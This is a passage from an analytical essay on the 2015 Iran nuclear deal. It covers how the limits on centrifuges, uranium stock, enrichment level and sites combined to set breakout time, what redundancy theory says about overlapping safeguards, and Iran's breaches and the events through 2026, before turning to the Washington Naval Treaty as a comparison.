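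Three months later, Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2014) listed the exchange first in *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran*. They criticized a version that would have let Iran keep 8,000 or more IR-1 centrifuges while its uranium stock fell towards zero. They wanted cuts in both, which would reinforce each other, and objected to treating them as a zero-sum game in which a cut in one allowed more of the other.

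The journalist Gareth Porter disagreed in *US Demand for Deep Centrifuge Cut Is a Diplomatic Ploy* (2014). He argued that cutting Iran's stock of enriched uranium to near zero would have the same effect on breakout time as removing most of its installed centrifuges. Iran was willing to accept the smaller stock, he wrote, but not the loss of the centrifuges, which had become highly symbolic. He cited his opponents' own graph, which showed that breakout would take close to a year with 10,000 centrifuges and no enriched uranium. Albright and his colleagues had already called a stock of zero unachievable, because working centrifuges keep adding to it and the tanks connected to them always hold some of the product.

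*Resolving Key Nuclear Issue Turns on Iran-Russia Deal* (Global Issues, 2014) cites a September Associated Press report that American negotiators had proposed accepting a smaller cut in Iran's centrifuges in exchange for a larger cut in its uranium stockpile. In October, Common Dreams (2014) described a compromise under serious discussion that would combine the two limits. Earlier American demands had relied on cutting centrifuges alone.

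The ideal formula shows what negotiators gained and lost. All the times below assume tails of 0.4 percent and 0.9 SWU per machine.

| Terms | If Iran complies until breakout | If the stock grows without limit | If all 19,000 centrifuges return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 centrifuges, no tight stock limit | 11.7 months | 11.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 2,000 centrifuges, 300 kg | 26.3 months | 11.7 months | 2.8 months |
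| 5,060 centrifuges, 300 kg (the deal) | 10.4 months | 4.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 8,000 centrifuges, no stock | 7.9 months | 2.9 months | 3.3 months |

The criticism is right if the deal is compared with one that allowed 2,000 centrifuges and 300 kg of enriched uranium. Those limits would have given a breakout time of more than two years, or about one year if the stockpile limit failed. The actual deal allowed 3,060 more centrifuges, which eliminated that extra time.

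But Iran probably would never have accepted such terms. A more realistic alternative was a deal that relied on the centrifuge limit alone, which would have left no overlap to trade away. Compared with that alternative, the actual deal's reliance on a small stock gave more protection if Iran brought the stored centrifuges back into use, but less if the stock grew.

By December 2014 Albright was prepared to accept 4,000 to 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges, well short of 8,000, if the stock of enriched uranium gas stayed below about 500 kg. The deal allowed slightly more enriching centrifuges (5,060) but a smaller stock (300 kg).

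### Which limit Iran could reverse more easily

Albright objected to the exchange mainly because a running plant makes more low-enriched uranium every month, so Iran would have to keep shipping it out or diluting it. In the words of the June 2014 paper, Iran would have to "constantly do something it may simply choose to stop doing one day". If it stopped, it could blame a broken conversion line or a late shipment. With 10,000 centrifuges, it would gain almost 250 kg of gas a month, or about 500 kg in two months. A limit close to zero would be worse, because Iran would keep breaking it by accident and the other parties would get used to ignoring the violations.

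Supporters of a small stock could answer that removing the existing uranium was very hard to reverse. One option was to send it to Russia, which could make it into fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr. The Brookings commentary pointed out that Iran could no longer use the uranium once it had left the country. Iran could quickly stop giving up new uranium, but the permitted centrifuges, producing 100 kg a month, would need eight years to replace 10,000 kg.

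The monthly build-up matters more when Iran has more centrifuges. With 10,000 machines and a starting stock of 300 kg, two months of withheld shipments would cut the ideal breakout time by a third, from 5.3 months to 3.5. With the 5,060 machines of the final deal, the same delay would cut it from 10.4 months to 9.0. Albright accepted this in principle, telling the Senate in 2014 that exceeding a stock limit would pose minimal risk as long as the number of centrifuges was small. After the deal was signed, he added that the other parties should accept no excuse for going over 300 kg, because Iran could always stop enriching for a while or dilute the surplus itself.

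The centrifuge limit was reversible too. Albright's institute tried to design ways to disable centrifuge plants without destroying equipment, but found that Iran could undo them in less than six months of diligent work. North Korea reversed similar measures at its plutonium plants faster than some American officials expected. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) listed this "untested" disablement among its objections to the American estimate. The final deal went further by moving the surplus machines into monitored storage, but Iran still owned them.

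At the levels the negotiators chose, Iran could have reversed either limit about equally quickly. Over two months, withholding uranium would have shortened breakout time by 1.4 months, and reinstalling IR-1s at two cascades a month would have shortened it by 1.2. Reinstalling the more powerful IR-2ms instead, at 4 SWU each, would have shortened it by nearly four months, so the centrifuge limit could have been faster to undo.

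Iran's excuses would have differed, though. A shipment can be late for innocent reasons, but Iran could not take hundreds of centrifuges out of sealed storage by accident. Albright thought Iran might remove them openly, in retaliation for what it called broken American promises, while denying that it wanted a bomb. The other parties would then have known what Iran was doing but still have had to agree on whether it was a breakout.

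## Limits on sites, separate measurements and secret plants

The limit on sites is not part of the breakout formula because a centrifuge does the same work wherever it is. The limit confined enrichment to Natanz and barred Iran from building new enrichment plants.

### What the limit on sites added

Iran built Fordow in secret, and Western governments revealed it in 2009. By late 2013, according to Perkovich and colleagues, it held about 2,700 IR-1s, some of them enriching uranium to 20 percent. The deal let Iran keep 1,044 IR-1s there. If Iran had fed uranium into these as well as the machines at Natanz, the ideal breakout time would have fallen from 10.4 months to 8.6. Doubling the centrifuges at Natanz would have shortened it far more.

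Fordow mattered mainly because it was inside a mountain. A year's warning was meant to leave time for an attack, but bombs might not reach this plant. On their own, Fordow's machines would have needed over four years to produce enough uranium for a bomb, even with the whole permitted stock. But if Iran had first enriched enough uranium to 20 percent at Natanz, Fordow could have done the rest in about six months. The site limit therefore barely lengthened the breakout time, but it made an attack during that time more likely to succeed.

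The site limit also made a breach easier to prove. Inspectors only had to find a plant of any size enriching uranium outside Natanz, whereas showing that Iran had exceeded the stock limit required weighing uranium in several chemical forms. They could also concentrate their instruments and daily visits at Natanz, the only permitted plant.

The weakness of the limit on Fordow was that Iran kept the tunnels and some of the centrifuges. Perkovich and colleagues noted that Fordow might still be useful as a hard-to-hit plant if Iran ever abandoned the deal. After year 10, Iran could also have installed newer centrifuges there as long as it did not enrich uranium with them. For the last five years of the site limit, Iran could therefore have had a modern plant inside the mountain that needed only uranium to start enriching.

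### How inspectors measured each unit

Each limit needed its own measurement, and inspectors also tracked the parts and raw material that a new plant would need.

| What inspectors checked | How they checked it | How Iran might defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Counting machines at Natanz; sealing and monitoring those in storage | Building machines elsewhere |
| Stock | Weighing containers and analysing samples | Hiding uranium or delaying its declaration |
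| Enrichment level | Instruments on the plant's pipes, backed by samples | Tampering with an instrument |
| Sites | Visits to declared sites and requests to enter suspect ones | Keeping a site's location secret |
| Centrifuge parts | An inventory of rotor tubes and bellows | Making or importing parts in secret |
| Uranium ore | Accounts of ore concentrate from the mill onwards | Using a secret mine or supplier |

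Inspectors could use some of these measurements to catch errors in others. Albright expected the permitted centrifuges to produce about 100 kg of gas a month at 3.67 percent. Suppose Iran had enriched to 5 percent instead and fooled the instrument that measures the enrichment level. By the formula, each kilogram of uranium would have taken 6.1 SWU instead of 3.9, so the same machines would have produced 64 kg of gas a month. Inspectors weighing the product would have seen output drop by about a third.

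Inspectors could also check any claim by Iran that broken centrifuges were to blame. Albright told the Senate that, under the 2013 interim agreement, Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of the rotor assemblies it had used to replace failed machines. The agency confirmed that rotor production was consistent with those replacements. To hide the higher enrichment level, Iran would have needed to falsify the instrument reading, the weight of the product and the record of breakages, and make all three agree.

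Engineers call this approach functional diversity. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of aircraft that measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite signals. A fault in one method is less likely to affect the others than if all three used air pressure. A fault could still affect more than one, because the instruments share an aircraft and the people who maintain it. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same workers refitted the oil lines on all three engines and left out the seals each time, and several engines failed.

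The same inspectorate made the separate measurements in Iran, and Iran's government controlled the inspectors' access. Iran could have stopped the counting, weighing and sampling at once by expelling the inspectors, and it did begin to restrict their access in 2021. But expulsion would have been obvious, and Iran would have had the same centrifuges and uranium as the day before, so the other parties would still have had most of the calculated breakout time. It would have been worse if several measurements had stopped working without anyone noticing.

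### Why it matters whether safeguards fail separately

The case for overlap in government goes back to a 1969 article by the political scientist Landau. It opens with the emergency landing of an airliner whose pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a damaged rudder. Landau thought public agencies could compensate for one another's failures in the same way. Reformers at the time wanted to remove all duplication between agencies, which would have required each one to be perfectly reliable.

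Landau's argument drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 that a machine could be more reliable than its parts. Von Neumann's method was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the result most of them gave. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau stressed that this could be cheap, because the chance of failure falls exponentially as backups are added.

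Suppose Iran enriches uranium to 5 percent, and two measurements each have a one in ten chance of missing it. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a hundred. A third such measurement would lower the chance to one in a thousand. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor making the same calculation for a car with separate brake circuits.

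The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure is a single event or error that defeats several safeguards at once. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. Downer writes that the industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures.

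If a tenth of each measurement's failures have a common cause and the rest are independent, there is a 1 percent chance that the common cause makes all the measurements fail, however many there are. The table shows the chance that every measurement misses the breach.

| Number of measurements | All failures independent | A tenth from a common cause | Half from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
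| 2 | 1 percent | 1.8 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 1.1 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 4 | 0.01 percent | 1.0 percent | 5.0 percent |

If measurements share a tenth of their failures, a second one still helps a great deal, but a fourth adds almost nothing. If they share half, even the second only halves the risk, and it is better to look for the common cause than to add another measurement.

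This calculation applies more directly to the deal's measurements than to its limits. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish two cases in which different means do the same job. In the first, the planner needs only the best result. American nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles are an example, because any of them could have devastated the Soviet Union. In the second, the planner uses all the results, as Germany did with fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. The deal's measurements were like the first case, because one alarm is enough to reveal a breach. Its limits were more like the second, because the limits on centrifuges and uranium both added months to the same breakout time.

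Jones's one-tenth also comes from engineering, where failures are accidents. A state that wants to cheat will look for a common cause of failure and exploit it. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, makes this point about nuclear security, where intelligent attackers may think of an attack the designers did not. Iran's obvious choice was to build another plant in secret.

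### A secret enrichment plant

American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably use secret facilities to make highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Arms Control Association calls this a "sneak-out". Albright argued in 2014 that the judgement was out of date. In 2007 Iran had few centrifuges and was secretly building the Fordow plant. The plant's exposure did Iran a lot of harm, including the loss of some of Russia's goodwill, and Albright thought Iran would not risk building another secret plant unless it was more confident of keeping it hidden. He thought Iran was more likely to expand its declared plants under a civilian pretext and decide later whether to use them, a secret plant, or both.

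Both views depend on how likely Iran thought it was to be caught cheating. If inspectors monitored the declared plants strictly but searched poorly for secret ones, a secret plant would become more attractive. Tight limits at Natanz could therefore lead Iran to build a secret plant elsewhere if it was determined to cheat.

The limits applied to the whole country, but inspectors could not count centrifuges or weigh uranium in a building they did not know about. A secret plant would defeat the limits on centrifuges, stock and enrichment level together, even if every instrument at Natanz gave correct readings. The breakout formula would still describe how fast the secret plant worked, but the other parties would not know what numbers to put into it.

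The declared limits would still affect how large a secret plant had to be. The next table gives the number of centrifuges needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year, under ideal conditions with tails of 0.4 percent. The figures are based on 0.9 SWU a year for an IR-1 and 4 for an IR-2m. The IR-8 was an experimental model that Iran said could do 16 times the work of an IR-1.

| Uranium available to the secret plant | IR-1 | IR-2m | IR-8, if Iran's claim was right |
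|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,260 | 1,180 | 330 |
| The permitted 300 kg of gas, plus natural uranium | 4,380 | 990 | 270 |
| Enough at 3.67 percent for a whole bomb | 1,950 | 440 | 120 |
| Enough at 20 percent for a whole bomb | 540 | 120 | 35 |

Moving the permitted stock to the secret plant would reduce the number of machines needed there by only a sixth, and inspectors at Natanz would notice that the uranium was gone. Without the limits on stock and enrichment level, Iran could have openly built up much more useful material and then moved it. So these two limits restricted a secret plant only if it used declared uranium.

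The type of centrifuge matters more. A plant with a few hundred advanced machines would be much easier to hide than one with 5,000 IR-1s, and it would need fewer foreign parts. The deal restricted research on advanced centrifuges for about eight years, which did little to lengthen the official breakout time but made a small secret plant harder to build.

Inspectors would have to find a secret plant mostly by tracking its supplies. A plant starting from natural uranium needs about eight tonnes of it for one bomb, as well as rotors for every machine. The deal tracked both. It also required Iran to buy sensitive nuclear equipment through an approved channel, so any purchase outside the channel was a violation, whatever its purpose. Iran would have had to hide its uranium, rotors and foreign purchases, because inspectors needed to discover only one of them.

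These checks were fairly independent, but they depended on good starting figures. Albright wanted Iran to declare how many centrifuges it had ever made, how much natural uranium it had produced, and what raw materials and equipment it held. If Iran had hidden 2,000 rotors before inspectors began their inventory, the rotor accounts would still have balanced for 20 years. If it had also hidden uranium, the ore accounts would not have shown it.

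Inspectors could also ask to visit a suspect site. Perkovich and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely, in most cases, that Iran could use the 24-day delay to remove evidence of work with nuclear material. It might remove evidence of other work, such as detonator tests. Presumably it might also remove evidence of a rotor workshop, or of a plant that had not yet received uranium. Inspectors therefore had the best chance of proving a violation after a plant had started work, when there was less time left to stop it.

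If a secret plant is designed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a year, the other parties have the whole year to respond only if they find it on its first day of operation. If they find it after nine months, they have three months left, and the deal's procedures for inspection, complaint and sanctions could take nearly all of that. The site limit also helps here, because the other parties could object to the plant as soon as they found it, even half-built, without first working out how much uranium it could enrich.

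### How extra safeguards can backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. Landau's argument, by contrast, suggests adding them until the risk is acceptably low. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan described three ways extra guards could backfire: they could introduce a common-cause failure, each guard could leave the work to the others, and managers could take more risks because they felt protected.

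Aircraft engines illustrate the common-cause problem. In Downer's example, each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on a single engine. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8 percent. With four, it rises to 3.9 percent, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any of them could secretly work for terrorists.

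In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms at a guarded site. Only infiltration by insiders made security decline as managers hired more guards. Guards who relied on one another wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overconfidence alone did not reverse the benefit of hiring, but it left the site more exposed to infiltration.

Bunn replied to Sagan that nobody had measured how strong these effects were. In one of Sagan's models, each added guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard, and a force of six is useless. Bunn changed the model so that each addition multiplies effectiveness by 0.85, and effectiveness no longer fell to zero. A larger force might also let guards work in pairs, which makes betrayal harder. Apostolakis (2004) went further, arguing in *Redundancy and nuclear security* that redundancy, as Sagan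 discussed it, had little relevance to nuclear security.

All three mechanisms could affect a treaty. A secret plant is a common-cause failure. At worst, extra limits add no protection against it, whereas extra guards create more chances of infiltration. Extra limits could, however, do harm through cascades, in which one failure causes the next. *Redundancy Killers*, a 1998 paper on safety-critical systems, distinguishes cascades from failures with a common external cause. Iran had said that if sanctions returned, it might stop observing the deal "in whole or in part", so punishing a breach of one limit could have ended the others. Each additional limit gave the parties another possible breach to argue about, and the limit on stock was easy to exceed by accident.

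Diffusion of responsibility could affect the governments enforcing the limits, though not the limits themselves, since a cap on kilograms works just as well alongside a cap on centrifuges. Each government might wait for another to complain, especially if its companies were doing business in Iran. The deal reduced this danger by letting any party start a complaint, and any permanent member of the Security Council could in effect bring back UN sanctions on its own. But at least one government still had to be willing to act.

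Sagan's example of overconfidence was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers feared that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from working. Their managers dropped their objection to the launch after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold stiffened both. The negotiators similarly relied on one limit to justify loosening another when they allowed more centrifuges in return for a smaller stock. They had at least calculated the effect on breakout time, whereas the shuttle managers had not calculated the effect of cold on both seals.

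The more serious risk of overconfidence was outside the breakout calculation. Albright warned in 2014 that once a deal was in force and trade with Iran was growing, many countries would watch less closely for illegal sales of nuclear equipment. Those sales were among the few signs that could reveal a secret plant, so a deal that succeeded in limiting the declared programme could have made a hidden one harder to find.

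## What happened as Iran dropped the limits, 2019 to 2026

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. Iran kept to the four limits for another year. On 8 May 2019 its president, Hassan Rouhani, announced that Iran would stop observing the 300 kg stock limit. According to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*, Rouhani gave the remaining parties 60 days to deliver sanctions relief, after which Iran would enrich beyond 3.67 percent. Within two years Iran had broken all four limits and cut back the inspections.

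### The order of the breaches

The IAEA dated the breaches in a series of reports to its board. The first was *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), and most later reports had the same title.

| Date | Limit | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Stock | Held 205.0 kg of uranium, against a limit of 202.8 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment level | Enriched above 3.67 percent, to about 4.5 |
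| 9 November 2019 | Sites | Began enriching at Fordow |
| 5 January 2020 | Centrifuges | Renounced the limit on their number |
| 14 November 2020 | Centrifuges | Fed uranium into advanced machines in the main Natanz plant |
| 4 January 2021 | Enrichment level | Began enriching to 20 percent |
| 23 February 2021 | None (verification) | Stopped the extra inspections the deal required |
| April 2021 | Enrichment level | Began enriching to 60 percent |

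The first breach put Iran 2.2 kg, or about 1 percent, over the stockpile limit. By the formula, that much uranium saved the permitted centrifuges less than a day's work. Only 184.1 kg of the stock was gas that Iran could have fed straight into them. A week later, the IAEA confirmed the second breach using instruments on the plant's pipes. Iran reported an enrichment level of about 4.5 percent the same day.

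Iran was just as open about Fordow. In a letter the IAEA received on 5 November 2019, Iran asked for inspectors to be there the next day. They came and watched a cylinder of uranium gas arrive from Natanz. Iran began enriching in two cascades on 9 November, and by 22 January 2020 all six cascades were running, with 1,044 centrifuges in total.

The Iranian government's *I.R. of Iran's Fifth Step Statement on JCPOA Commitments Reduction* (2020) renounced the limit on centrifuges, which it called the "last operational limitation". Little changed at first. Two months later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) reported that no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges were enriching uranium in the main plant at Natanz and that the surplus machines were still under monitoring.

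Iran had already expanded in another way, by keeping the enriched uranium that its research centrifuges made in the pilot plant at Natanz, where it tested new models. The largest cascades there had 164 IR-4s, 164 IR-2ms and 72 IR-6s. If each of these 400 machines did 4 SWU a year, the figure used above for the IR-2m, they added about a third to the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s in the main plant. Counting only those IR-1s therefore understated how fast Iran could enrich.

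*Iran Adds to Breaches of Nuclear Deal with Enrichment Push* (Murphy, 2019) reported that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was 372.3 kg in early November 2019, up 167 kg in four months. In the next three and a half months, Iran added another 649 kg. At 0.9 SWU each, the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could have made only about 72 kg a month at 4.5 percent, so much of the rest must have come from Fordow and the research machines. The limits on sites and on research had therefore been helping to hold down the stock, although neither sets a limit in kilograms.

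### How far the breakout time fell

In 2019 the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) judged the early breaches reversible and too small to significantly change the breakout time. Iran still had many tonnes less enriched uranium than before the deal, and USIP thought it would need to quadruple its stock. That November, the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran’s Retaliatory Moves* called the restart at Fordow a very serious escalation, but not a near-term threat by itself.

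By 19 February 2020 the stock had reached 1,020.9 kg, five times its July level. Albright and Burkhard's estimate of 3.8 months dates from that point. The later estimates came from American officials, who did not show their calculations. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that the breakout time had been about 12 months in 2018 and was now about 12 days. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said it was one or two weeks, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency said it was probably less than one week.

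The last column below gives the ideal formula's result for Iran's uranium stock at each date, with the number of centrifuges held at the permitted 5,060 to show only the effect of the uranium.

| Date | Published estimate | Author | Assumptions | Ideal time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | No significant change | USIP | Stock far below its size before the deal | 10.4 months |
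| November 2019 | No near-term threat | Arms Control Association | Each breach taken by itself | 8 to 9 months |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months | Albright and Burkhard | Simulated cascades, with time for set-up | 4.1 months |
| February 2023 | About 12 days | Kahl | None given | 10 days |
| July 2024 | One or two weeks | Blinken | None given | 5 to 10 days |
| May 2025 | Probably under a week | Defense Intelligence Agency | None given | 5 days |

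The 10-day figure assumes that Iran started from 42 kg of uranium at 60 percent and left tails of 0.4 percent. With more 60 percent uranium than it needed, Iran could have used 49 kg and left tails of 20 percent, which would have cut the work from 122 SWU to 62 and the time to five days on the same machines. By then Iran had far more than 5,060 IR-1s' worth of capacity, so the officials were presumably allowing for delays that the formula leaves out.

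Dropping the stock limit took the most months off the ideal breakout time. Even if Iran had added no centrifuges, the uranium it held in February 2020 would have cut that time from 10.4 months to 4.1. Adding Fordow's centrifuges brought it down to 3.4 months, and then adding the 400 research centrifuges brought it to 2.6. If Iran had run all those extra centrifuges but kept its stock at 300 kg, the time would have been 6.7 months.

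The loss of the limit on enrichment level then cut breakout time from months to days. The decline was slow and publicly visible, taking three and a half years to reach Kahl's figure of 12 days.

The February 2020 figures also show a weakness in counting kilograms. More than a quarter of the stock, 268.5 kg, was uranium enriched to no more than 2 percent, from the smaller research cascades. It contained less than a tenth of the enrichment work in the whole stock, so the IAEA's total made Iran look somewhat closer to a bomb than it was. A year later the same measure would have made Iran look further from a bomb than it was, because a kilogram enriched to 60 percent counts the same as one enriched to 2 percent.

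Some limits still held in late February 2020, a little under eight months after the first breach, and Albright and Burkhard thought a breakout starting then would take 3.8 months. On that estimate, Iran would have had enough uranium for a bomb about eleven and a half months after it first exceeded a limit, close to the year American officials had promised. But the other parties could have used all of that time only if they had started preparing a response as soon as Iran was 2.2 kg of uranium over the limit.

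### Small steps and slow responses

Iran had planned the breaches as a series. In *Iran Announces New Nuclear Deal Breach*, Davenport and Masterson describe a new step every 60 days in retaliation for the American withdrawal, ending with a fifth that Iran called its "final remedial" step. Each step was small enough for the remaining parties to argue that it did not yet justify ending the deal.

Britain, France and Germany began the deal's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, six months after the first breach. They could have taken the complaint to the Security Council within weeks, but no remaining party asked for UN sanctions until August 2025. By 2023 the breakout time was 12 days, far shorter than the deal's 12 weeks of procedures, so the threat of sanctions could no longer have stopped a breakout in time.

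Analysts disagreed at the time about how much harm the breaches had already done. USIP had called them reversible. In *Iran Commits Multiple Violations of the Nuclear Deal, Several Non-Reversible* (2019), a memo from FDD, an American think tank opposed to the deal, David Albright and Andrea Stricker replied that some were not fully reversible. Both positions have some merit, because Iran could ship out uranium or switch off Fordow, but its engineers would keep what they had learned from running advanced centrifuges.

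Having four limits gave Iran four separate things to break, which can help a government that wants to stay just short of provoking a response. With a single limit, such as one on breakout time, Iran could not have presented each step as a limited and separate measure.

I doubt that the number of limits was the main problem, though, and the chronology gives two reasons.

Iran also exceeded individual limits in small steps. It raised the enrichment level from 4.5 percent to 20 and then 60, and its stock from 1 percent over the cap to five times the cap. The United States had already imposed its harshest sanctions before Iran broke any limit, so it could no longer threaten the penalty that was supposed to deter the first breach. The other parties had never agreed in advance how to respond to a small excess.

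### Why the record is a poor test of the design

Iran breached the stock limit alone for just one week, in July 2019, and after that it was in breach of at least two limits at once. The calculated cases of one limit failing alone therefore have no real counterpart in the record, and the share of the damage assigned above to each limit comes from the formula.

Inspectors also confirmed the breaches quickly because Iran announced them and told inspectors where to look. That is little evidence of how well they would have done against a state that was hiding its centrifuges or falsifying its records. The 2020 report mentions two unresolved issues of that kind: particles of processed natural uranium at a place Iran had not declared, and carbon fibre for rotor tubes that was not under the agency's continuous surveillance.

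Iran also did not try to break out. In early 2020, after renouncing the limit on using its stored IR-1 centrifuges, it left them largely unused, which suggests that it was holding back for political reasons. Nobody knows whether an attempt would really have taken 3.8 months in 2020 or 12 days in 2023. The record offers evidence on whether governments respond to small breaches, but because the United States had withdrawn, it is hard to say how they would have behaved if every party had still been complying with the deal.

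### The strikes of 2025 and the end of the deal

After February 2021, inspectors still weighed uranium at the declared plants under an older agreement, but they could no longer keep a continuous account of centrifuges and their parts. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. This started a 12-day war, during which the United States joined the bombing.

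The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that enrichment had effectively stopped. Of the quantities the deal limited, the bombing reduced the number of centrifuges but has not been shown to have removed the uranium.

Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and inspectors have been unable to check it since. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks. PBS News reports that the material is probably buried under three damaged sites. It is enough for ten bombs at 42 kg each. Because the uranium needs so little further enrichment, about 30 IR-2m centrifuges could finish one bomb's worth in a year, and a cascade of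 174 could do it in one to two months. The official estimates from before the war no longer apply, since nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges still work or whether Iran can reach the uranium.

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany asked for UN sanctions to return, and a month later they did. Iran declared the deal over on 18 October 2025. The end of the deal removed both the limits and the mechanism that had let one permanent member of the Security Council restore sanctions without facing a veto. The loss of that mechanism mattered within a year, when the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described action as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and both have a veto.

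### The position in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In this second war they hit nuclear facilities, among other targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while under threat of attack. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network that the 2025 strikes had targeted.

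Talks have mostly been about pausing all enrichment. In April 2026 the United States asked for a 20-year pause and Iran offered a "single digit" number of years, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026). By May the two sides were discussing at least 12 years, according to Axios' *U.S. and Iran closing in on one-page memo to end war* (2026). They reached an interim agreement in mid-June, but it soon collapsed.

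A pause is a limit of zero on enrichment. Like the old limit on sites, it makes a breach easy to prove once inspectors find it, but finding it is harder. Ray Takeyh of the Council on Foreign Relations warned in an analysis that Iran could build many small workshops with advanced centrifuges and challenge foreigners to find them all. With uranium enriched to 60 percent in the country, such a workshop would need only a few dozen machines, so how well a pause works depends heavily on what happens to the existing stock.

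The two sides still disagree about what to do with Iran's enriched uranium. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) describes the stock as Washington's main concern, while RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports Tehran's refusal to send it abroad. Iran could dilute it instead, an option unnamed sources described to Israel Hayom (2026) in May. But diluting 440.9 kg to 3.67 percent with natural uranium would produce about 8.8 tonnes, more than 40 times what the 2015 deal allowed.

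The same sources said that after a pause of up to 15 years, Iran wanted to enrich uranium to 3.6 percent and keep no stockpile. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* pieced together a similar Iranian proposal of 26 February from officials' descriptions. Under that proposal, Iran would enrich to fuel its planned reactors and would not accumulate enriched uranium gas. These terms would restore two of the old limits, on enrichment level and stockpile size, in a stricter form. The published accounts give no figure for centrifuges.

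That omission could matter more than the zero stockpile. Even starting with no stockpile, a plant able to fuel one large power reactor could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about two weeks, plus the time to rearrange its cascades.

A senior Iranian official said that in early November Iran sent Washington another nuclear proposal through Qatar, to be discussed only after the United States had met seven demands (Reuters, *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026). The official would not say what the proposal would limit.

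## Warships, banks and chip exports: other rules that limit several quantities

Iran announced its breaches in advance, so its record is weak evidence of what happens when someone quietly gets around one limit while keeping to the others. Better evidence comes from a navy that understated the weight of its ships, banks that can understate the risk of their loans, and a chip designer that built products to fall just under a threshold.

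### Tonnage and guns

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan agreed to limit their fleets. The treaty set separate limits for cruisers and for capital ships, such as battleships. According to a note to the treaty's tables on ibiblio, Italy could divide its capital-ship allowance as it liked, as long as no ship exceeded 35,000 tons and their combined tonnage stayed within a set total. The treaty also capped the guns on capital ships at 16 inches in calibre, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924). Cruisers could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches.

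Each limit blocked a way round another. The limit per ship stopped a country from using its total tonnage on a few very large ships, and the limit on total tonnage stopped it from building any number of ships at the maximum size. The treaty also defined a capital ship, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, as one that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. A 9,000-ton ship with battleship guns would therefore have counted towards a navy's capital-ship total, even if the navy called it a cruiser.

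Italy's cruiser *Gorizia*, launched in 1930, broke the treaty's tonnage limit but kept to its gun limit. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* gives its displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, as 11,683 tons by the treaty's standard measure, 17 percent over the limit. Its eight main guns had the maximum permitted calibre, 8 inches. Italy used the extra weight for armour, and TroveStar ranks *Gorizia* and its three sister ships among the best-protected heavy cruisers of the 1930s.

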